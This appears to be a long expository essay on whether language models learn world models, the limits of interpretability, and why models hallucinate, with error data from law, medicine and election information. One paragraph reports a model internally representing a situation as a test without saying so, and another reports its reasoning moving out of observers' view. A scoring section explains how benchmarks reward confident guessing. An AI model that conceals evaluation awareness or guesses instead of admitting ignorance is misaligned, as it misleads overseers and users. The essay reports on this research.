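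*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) gives a different explanation of the third network's errors. The researchers found an accurate map inside the network. At one layer, they could read 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also in effect moved the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for another one next to the destination. The network then chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used patterns for random intersections.

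Another of their tests comes close to LeCun's definition because it has a state, an action and a next state. They put the pattern for an intersection into the network, gave the network a turn, and recorded which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of the streets tested and among the top five for 93.3%. So a network trained only to predict the next token can learn something that works as a world model, at least for a world with 4,516 places where nothing unexpected happens.

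Beckmann and colleagues think the errors come from the network losing track of its position on this map. It has to fit the patterns for thousands of intersections into a few hundred dimensions, so the patterns overlap. On long routes, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network then produces a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This would explain why the random errors that Vafa and colleagues introduced did less damage to the reconstructed map than the network's own errors, which would be systematic.

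When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every turn, the share of routes with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two thirds of the faulty routes. But success with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score for accepting the same continuations rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. The model losing its place is therefore part of the problem, but a large part of the other two failures remains unexplained.

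Their reply also doesn't change the original conclusion for the two networks trained on shortest routes, where only 13% and 17% of intersections met the same standard. The training data made the biggest difference. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves, while one trained on random games was barely affected. Games between good players and trips by taxi drivers with a destination leave out most of what is possible, and so does human writing.

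Results also depend on the design of the network and the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with 48 layers did much better on the taxi routes than shallower ones. It also changed the test so that networks didn't have to plan routes longer than those in training, which makes its scores hard to compare with the original ones.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

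Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

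They then trained the network a little further to give the force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had already organised its knowledge around masses, positions and speeds, a small amount of further training should have been enough. But its predicted forces were poor, even for the planets of our own solar system.

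To find out what law the network was following, the researchers ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. On five samples of simulated solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found the correct law every time when it was run on a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and speeds.

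That comparison may be somewhat unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The network was given only positions, so it probably couldn't have worked out the strength of the force in new solar systems even if it had learned Newton's law. This doesn't explain its poor results for our own solar system, where each planet's mass is fixed.

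*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies that the network had learned a different model. In a simplified version of the experiment, networks with a long context fitted ellipses to the past positions, as Kepler did. Quantities from Newton's theory appeared only when the researchers cut the context to two positions. Two positions make it hard to fit an ellipse, but they are just enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all the information about its past that Newton's theory requires. The evidence for both models comes from linear probes, so it is weaker than the evidence for the board in Othello-GPT.

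If the reply is right, the orbit network learned something general, since ellipses also describe orbits in solar systems the network has never seen. But ellipses don't help with other questions about gravity. A network can therefore have an excellent model of what it predicts and still lack the model a physicist would want for a new problem.

Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in large language models. In their 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues fixed where all three people sat. The study also tested pairs of different clue sets that left the same seating arrangements possible. GPT-4 should have accepted the same further clues for both sets in a pair, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1. Newer models solve much harder puzzles, but a high score on puzzles doesn't show how consistently a model tracks what the clues allow.

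### How much of a large model researchers can explain

Researchers have not explained any large language model as fully as they have explained the network that adds modulo 113. The Anthropic researchers who traced how a model adds 36 and 59 said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. His team at Anthropic used to aim for a complete explanation, but now gives priority to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

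One reason for the change is that the teams now have useful methods that don't explain the mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports training one copy of a model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the words must contain much of the vector's information. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model's activity represented the situation as a test, although its written output didn't mention this. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a description may include things the vector doesn't represent. The researchers therefore checked their main examples by other methods.

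Some researchers are more optimistic about explaining the mechanism itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons examined in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron does would not fully explain the model's answers, which depend on how millions of neurons combine.

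Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. So the model builds its answer from parts that it also uses for unrelated facts, whereas a search engine's records don't share parts in this way.

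Without a complete account of how current models work, nobody can show from a model's weights whether it has a general model of the world or only a large collection of associations. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. More of the reasoning relevant to this dispute therefore now happens inside the model, where researchers find it hardest to observe.

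### Representation as a form of compression

Compression and representation need not be rival explanations. A network can compress a text by tracking the state of affairs it describes, just as a short rule can replace a multiplication table.

A network can encode Othello moves in fewer bits if it tracks the board. Othello-GPT's training games consist of random legal moves. When 10 moves are legal, the best possible code for the next one takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A network without information about the board that gave equal probability to all 60 squares where players can move would need log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits. Tracking the board therefore saves about 2.6 bits on that move. It saves a similar amount in games that nobody has played before, while a stored list of games would help only with the games on the list.

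However, training on prediction rewards a network only for representing the parts of the world that affect the next tokens, and sometimes the network represents no more than that. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board, the boards often had some discs wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The taxi network gave similar representations to intersections with the same legal turns, and during training it learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell the intersections apart. The orbit network could predict positions with ellipses, so it did not need to represent forces.

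Whether models represent the world also matters for the smoothing version of the retrieval claim, which says that a model pools similar contexts. Two Othello games can reach the same board by the same moves in a different order. A network that represents the board can pool what it learned from both games, so it is both smoothing and representing. Its errors then depend on which states it fails to distinguish, and a user can't identify those states by checking how closely a question's wording matches the training text.

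## Why models make plausible errors where knowledge is thin

Even a network with an excellent model of the world can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, but it will have learned what an answer looks like. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible false statements like these *hallucinations*.

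### How a gap in knowledge becomes an answer

Training data that never mentions a particular person still contains many sentences in which a date follows "was born on". Smoothing pools those contexts, so the model assigns each date in the year a probability of roughly 1/365. It assigns very little probability to an admission of ignorance, because people seldom write one after "was born on". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives "actually never mind, I have no idea" as an example of an unlikely continuation.

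The flat distribution indicates that the model lacks the fact. But the software draws one date from it and shows the user only that date, which looks exactly like one the model has learned. A search engine that lacked the fact would usually return an empty list.

The same thing happens with answers that have more parts. In November 2025, researchers asked GPT-5 what "PGGB" stands for, and it answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". This is wrong, although the words have the right initials and suit a technical abbreviation.

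Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of question-answer pairs and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Hallucination therefore comes from a difference between language models and ordinary retrieval systems.

### The share of facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on how often *calibrated* language models must hallucinate. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in the sense they use, if the statements it writes with a given probability appear, on average, with that same probability in the kind of text it was trained on.

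Pretraining tends to produce calibration, since it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus.

The proof relies on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. His method predicts that about 20% of further statements from the same sources would concern people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus. A calibrated model has to give dates for such people in about 20% of its birthday statements to match the text. It can only guess these dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. It will therefore get about 20% of birthday questions wrong, if people ask about each person as often as the text mentions them.

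The number of birthdays mentioned only once, 20 million, shows how many others are likely to be missing from the corpus. A large enough network might still memorise all 20 million and get them right.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of statements, s is the share that concern facts seen once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. With s = 20%, m = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the lower limit on the error rate is 18.0%. With only a million statements it falls to 7.7%, because Turing's estimate is less certain in a smaller sample. They also proved that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s (below 20.1% in the larger example), so the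 limit is not too pessimistic.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the facts have no pattern, so knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest. It also requires the model to be calibrated, giving answers about as often as answers appear in its training text. This excludes a model that avoids errors by always saying "I don't know." The proof assumes that the corpus contains no mistakes, which makes the result stronger, because mistakes in a real corpus would only add to the model's errors.

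The 2023 version also assumes that all unseen facts are equally likely to come up. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without this assumption, the error term grows with the size of the corpus, and for a large enough corpus the limit drops below zero and becomes uninformative.

More text won't necessarily solve the problem. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once barely changes as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate pages from their training data, which can turn a fact seen several times into one seen once.

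But the theorem does not imply that models will make errors on facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get these wrong. It does not imply errors in arithmetic either, because arithmetic has rules. Most titles of books and articles also appear in several places, yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since the weights must hold a great deal besides titles.

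### Generating a statement and judging it

Kalai and colleagues place hallucination in a wider theory of error. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random false ones, and the task is to tell which are valid. Any language model can take this test if the tester counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

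error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. For one unknown birthday, |V| is 1 and |E| is 364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so it rejects every date. It is then right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test. Its error rate in judging is 1/2, and the formula says that it must be wrong at least 99.73% of the time when it generates a date. The actual figure is 364/365, also 99.73%.

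The theory also covers errors with other causes. DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although it contains one, because the model reads the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. Reasoning can fix this kind of error because the answer, unlike an unrecorded birthday, can be worked out from the question itself.

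This applies to any system that learns to match a distribution of text, whether it retrieves or reasons, and even if it doesn't predict one word at a time. Hallucination is therefore poor evidence for the retrieval claim, though the claim is more useful for explaining where errors occur.

### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made the best-known measurements of this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the documents in a model's training corpus that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

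The count is rough, since only a third of a sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question. When people answered a similar set of questions with the relevant text available, they did best on the rare ones, which suggests that rare questions aren't inherently harder.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model had already done badly on them. So the documents probably helped the model answer correctly, and weren't just more common for easy questions.

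*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same pattern in GPT-4, whose accuracy declined from well-known to obscure subjects. Even for the most popular subjects, its accuracy was only 46%.

These are old models, and newer ones can store much rarer facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts, which now looks much too pessimistic. In the Google and Technion study described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the tested facts, even rare ones, though it still recalled the rare ones less often.

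### Signs that a model lacks the answer

A flat distribution and a sharply peaked one can produce the same sentence, but they are easy to tell apart with access to more than the sentence. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detected hallucinations from a model's internal activity, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions. The state of the network often differs when a model hallucinates, so Shalizi's remark that the model "isn't doing anything differently", which Farrell quotes in Programmable Mutter, is misleading on that point. The remark is correct about the procedure, since the model draws each token from a distribution either way.

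As with random slips in reasoning, the simplest check is to ask the question again. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, two independent answers have a 1 in 365 chance of agreeing. If it puts 90% of its probability on one date, the chance is at least 81%. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls answers *confabulations* when they lack support and change arbitrarily between attempts, as DeepSeek's three birthdays did.

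Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this check on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it declined to answer. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, and rounding may shift them by a percentage point.

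| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and a much smaller share of the right ones. It helped less with Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps because that model already declined to answer a third of the questions and so made fewer guesses for the check to remove.

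Agreement between a model's repeated answers is weaker evidence that they are correct when only a few answers are plausible. Suppose a model knows nothing about *Pell v. Marlow Drainage Board* except that courts dismiss 70% of such appeals and allow 30%. If it guesses the result at those rates, two independent guesses will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Agreement also doesn't reveal when the model has learned a popular misconception from its corpus.

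Post-training affects these signs in two ways that are easy to confuse because the word "calibration" is used for both. A model trained to say "I don't know" where it would have guessed a date no longer matches its corpus, so it becomes less calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, but this doesn't harm the user. The second change does. OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions showed that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards, so a user who could see those probabilities would have learned less from them about when to trust an answer.

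### How scoring rewards guesses

Models may have some information about what they don't know, yet they often answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. On most tests, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing a birthday therefore earns more on average (1/365 of a point) than admitting ignorance. The researchers examined ten widely used tests and found only one that could give any credit for saying "I don't know."

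The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues report for two OpenAI models show this effect. The last column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
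| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

In the first two rows, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher.

The table also shows that GPT-5-mini chose well which questions to decline. Without instructions, it was right on 43% of the questions it attempted. When told to guess, it attempted a further 61.7% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined.

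Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a penalty in the question itself. If the model should answer only when it is more than a fraction t sure, each error should cost t/(1 − t) points. For t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model with a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

if it answers, and zero if it declines. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.2 points on average, one that is 60% likely to be right costs 0.6, and the two choices are equal at exactly 75%.

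All four models in the earlier table were told the penalty for an error, and they declined to answer more often as it rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, each model scored below zero, so it would have done better to decline every question.

This incentive to guess is better established than its effect on models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short account of the same research, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Scores affect a model only if developers act on them, for example by choosing the version that does best. Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing more directly. If a checking program gives zero to both wrong answers and "I don't know", training makes both less probable whenever another attempt at the same question succeeds. It is unclear how much of current models' guessing comes from either route.

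### Error rates in 2026

Some tests now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, meaning it was right only slightly more often than it was wrong. It led because it gave few wrong answers, whereas GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 came next mainly because they gave more right ones. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version of the test (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience* results).

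In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. On the harder set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, with 79% of its answers right. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. (Its safeguards pass some requests to another Claude model. For the earlier Fable 5, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in the firm's general index, and the published scores included those answers.)

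The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, so it leaves out the questions a model gets right. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate is about 12 out of 21, or 57%, even though only about 13% of its full answers are wrong. The first figure measures how often the model fails to hold back when it lacks the answer, and the second measures how often a user who gets an answer will be misled.

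Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they give wrong answers to at most 4% of the questions. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. Its name indicates that it has fewer than 2 billion weights, so it can't store nearly as many facts as the largest models. It seems that developers can teach even a small model to decline when it lacks the answer, and that the model with the most knowledge still often guesses.

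### Static on the line, or hallucination throughout

In Programmable Mutter, Farrell treats hallucinations as transcription errors that arise as a model passes human culture from some people to others. On this view, a hallucination is no more a mistake by the model than static is a mistake by an old telephone line.

The comparison works well for facts in the corpus that the model garbles, such as the title of a published book. It works less well for an unrecorded birthday, because the corpus has no date to garble. A listener can also hear static, but a hallucinated date looks like any other date. A closer comparison might be a copyist who fills holes in a damaged manuscript with likely words and doesn't mark the additions.

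Kambhampati (2024), in *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, goes further and says that all models ever do is "hallucinate completions to the prompt". He means that the same process produces both true and false answers, by generating text that resembles the corpus. This explains why an answer's tone doesn't show whether it is true, and why checking it requires outside knowledge.

But if every output is a hallucination, the word no longer distinguishes reliable answers from unreliable ones. The amount of relevant text explains why models almost always get Einstein's birthday right and Kalai's wrong, but Kambhampati's remark does not. He adds in his slides that changing the prompt does not change the process that produces the outputs. Changing the prompt can still greatly affect how often the answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini answered 21% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly with no instruction and 77% when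 instructed to guess.

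## Errors in law, medicine and other specialised fields

It is easy to see why a model gets a stranger's birthday wrong, since nobody could work out the date. Errors on specialist questions are harder to diagnose. A wrong answer about an obscure court case can look like a wrong answer about a law that changed last month, but the two need different remedies.

### Four causes of specialised errors

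The fact a user wants may never have been in a model's training text. In 2023, the federal judge P. Kevin Castel penalised two lawyers in Manhattan for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*: "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The training text could not have contained these opinions because no court had written them.

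A fact may also appear in the training text so rarely that the model gives a more common one instead. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models which Supreme Court justice had written the main opinion in each of thousands of cases. The models named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 most often named Joseph Story, an influential judge of the early nineteenth century.

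Some wrong answers used to be correct, or are correct only in another place. Hicks describes 2026 research on legal briefs written by AI, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on court decisions that were no longer valid.

Finally, a model can recall something correctly but misapply it, such as by citing a real case for a point the case doesn't support. The models in the 2026 research also sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up.

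The retrieval claim predicts missing, displaced and outdated facts. A retrieval system can't return a fact it never stored, and some of the facts it did store may be out of date. But missing and outdated facts would also cause errors in a model that reasoned perfectly, since it couldn't deduce what a court decided last week. Displacement is better evidence for the claim, because the smoothing version predicts that the model's wrong answer will be the one most common in similar contexts. Misapplication hardly tests the claim, because a model that pools similar arguments and a trainee who reasons carelessly might both cite a real case for a point that such cases usually support.

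### Famous and obscure court cases

Dahl and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on law, though the models they tested date from 2023. They sampled 5,000 cases each from the US Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2 up to 14 kinds of question about these cases, in more than 800,000 queries. On questions with a recorded answer, such as who wrote an opinion, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

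Some questions, including the one about a case's central holding, have answers that no database records. For these, the researchers asked each model twice and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other, which would mean that at least one was false. Answers about central holdings contradicted each other at least 63% of the time. The true error rate must be higher, because this test misses cases where a model repeats the same false holding.

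All four models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, errors became less common as prominence rose, measured by how central a case is in the network of later citations. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply at around the 90th percentile of prominence.

These errors probably occur because little has been written about obscure judgments, not because the judgments are missing from the training data. American judgments are in the public domain, and Dahl and colleagues say that language models are known to have trained on them. Thousands of other judgments, textbooks and news reports may restate the holding of a landmark case, while a minor district court decision may appear only once. Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern in trivia questions, where accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents.

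Part of the difference between courts comes from the test itself. One question asked which court had decided a case, and the prompt included the citation, which names the series of law reports. The *U.S. Reports* covers only the Supreme Court, while the *Federal Reporter* covers 13 appeals courts and the *Federal Supplement* covers 94 district courts. A model that understood the citation but knew nothing about the case could guess correctly every time for the Supreme Court, about 8% of the time for an appeals court and 1% for a district court. This can't explain the effect of prominence, which the researchers measured within the Supreme Court.

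Among the appeals courts, the models did well on the circuits that cover New York and California, as one would expect given how much is written about them. But they did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases, and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. Commentators have had little time to write about new cases, so even an important one may be thinly covered.

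The models also tended to accept false premises. Dahl and colleagues asked them for the year the Supreme Court overruled a case it had never overruled, and for the dissent of a judge who had not dissented. The models often invented an answer. Llama 2 rejected nearly all of these questions, but often by wrongly stating that the case or the judge did not exist. Asking the models whether a case was real didn't help much, because they tended to answer yes even for invented cases.

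All four models were also more confident than their accuracy justified. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 6 for PaLM 2, so a lawyer using GPT-4 would have had less warning of its mistakes.

Models have improved greatly since then, as their scores on *AA-Omniscience* show. Newer legal tests also cover more than single facts. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test by the legal software company Harvey in which models do long pieces of legal work instead of answering questions about one case.

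### Invented citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. He says it mostly includes cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The number of new cases was falling, however, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks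 there are not that many cases "all things considered".

The fall may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, 232 more than the database held in late December 2025. If both counts follow the same rules, Charlotin found many of the older cases only later, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too. But lawyers are also using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If cases are falling while use is growing, the error rate per filing must be falling faster.

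An invented case is the easiest legal error to catch. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, offers a free tool that checks whether a citation matches one of more than 18 million in its collection. Hicks explains that other errors take more work to catch. Checking whether a decision still stands requires a *citator*, a service that tracks how later courts have treated it. Checking whether a case supports an argument requires reading the case, and spotting a harmful concession requires a lawyer who knows the client.

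A database of errors that judges noticed will therefore overcount invented cases relative to bad arguments. If lawyers now check that their citations exist, fewer invented cases will reach the courts even if models misapply real ones as often as before. The falling count is good evidence of progress on invented cases but little evidence about other kinds of error.

### Common and rare illnesses

The same causes can produce errors in medicine. A patient's own history was never in the training text. A rare illness can resemble a common one that doctors write about far more. Treatment advice changes, and the training text may contain more of the older advice than of its replacement. A model can also recall a drug's standard dose correctly but recommend it for a patient whose kidneys clear the drug too slowly.

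Displacement is harder to recognise in medicine than in law, because doctors should usually favour the common illness. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same symptoms, and 980 have a common illness while 20 have a rare one. A model that always names the common illness is right 98% of the time but misses every patient with the rare one. On a test where half the patients have each illness, the same model would score 50%. An overall accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the patients had each illness.

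A better test would add a finding that should change the answer. The odds of the rare illness start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. If a blood test result is 98 times as likely with the rare illness as with the common one, the odds become 98 to 49, or 2 to 1, making the rare illness the better answer. A model that weighs the evidence should switch, but one that has only learned which diagnosis usually follows these symptoms might not. That error would support the smoothing version of the retrieval claim.

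Diagnosis is easier in an examination question than in a real consultation because the examiner supplies the relevant facts, such as a blood test result, and leaves out most of the irrelevant ones. A patient may not know that a symptom is relevant, so the doctor has to ask about it or order a test. A model that has learned everything the examination requires could still fail in a consultation by answering before it asks for the information it needs. This kind of error has little to do with how much has been written about the illness. A high examination score is therefore better evidence of a model's recall and inference than of how well it would treat patients.

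### Voting rules and candidates

Election information requires little expertise, but it differs from place to place and changes often. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, describes a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, before the US midterm elections. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline.

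Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated a third of the time, Copilot's a quarter of the time and ChatGPT's a tenth of the time. The election rules were the same for every product, so the amount of text about a rule can't by itself determine how often a product gets it wrong. These products cite web pages, and the differences may come from how each one searches, how it uses what it finds or how readily it answers when it finds nothing useful.

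Earlier results were more encouraging. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI search summaries and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, but none in 402 answers in January and February 2026. ChatGPT's improvement is more convincing than Google's because ChatGPT continued to write full answers, while Google replaced many of its summaries during the second round with lists of links, which contain no deadlines that could be wrong.

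Accurate answers could still be incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time. Across both products' written answers, the list was incomplete every time for Arizona, 77.8% of the time for Michigan and 44.4% of the time for Pennsylvania. Arizona had at least nine candidates, and more were still filing. States United attributes the gaps mainly to these constant changes in who was running. The length of the list probably matters too. If a model has an independent 90% chance of including each candidate, it will name both candidates in a two-person race 81% of the time, but all nine in a nine-person race 39% of the time.

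The products did better when it was obvious that information was missing. They couldn't tell a voter where to vote without the voter's address, and ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its answers to that question, compared with only 33.6% of its answers to the others. Models seem to handle missing details in a question much more easily than gaps in their own knowledge.

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, published in the Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year. This may be a case of displacement, since about two thirds of states elect a senator in any federal election, and a model that pooled the states would predict a race in most of them. But the error could have another cause, as Schaul and Duncan found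 that chatbots often got false information from the websites they cited, and that AI seemed to have helped write many of those pages.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error when the company Forum AI tested four chatbots. The researchers behind these tests asked different questions and used different standards, so the error rates, which range from zero to 36%, mostly reflect differences between the tests and don't show a trend over time.

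### What predicts errors best

Specialisation is a poor predictor. Few subjects are more specialised than research mathematics, where models have found proofs that no document contained. Yet no expertise is needed to understand a list of candidates, and ChatGPT usually left someone out. Comparing a few questions helps to separate specialisation from the other possible predictors:

| Task | Specialised? | Does much text state the current answer? | Does the answer change? | Can a program check an answer? | Typical result |
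|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | No | Yes | Hardly ever | Yes, with a list | Right |
| Prove a new theorem | Yes | No | No | Yes, from the proof itself | Sometimes right, even on famous problems |
| State the holding of an obscure case | Yes | No | Seldom | No | Often wrong |
| List the candidates for governor of Arizona | No | No | Often | Yes, with the official list | Often incomplete |

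The amount of text that states the current answer predicts errors well for facts that a model has to remember. If a deadline stayed the same for thirty years and changed last month, the training corpus may contain thousands of pages about it, nearly all giving the old deadline and very few giving the new one. The model would then confidently give the old deadline every time. More text about the subject makes this kind of error more likely, whereas it makes errors about an obscure court case less likely.

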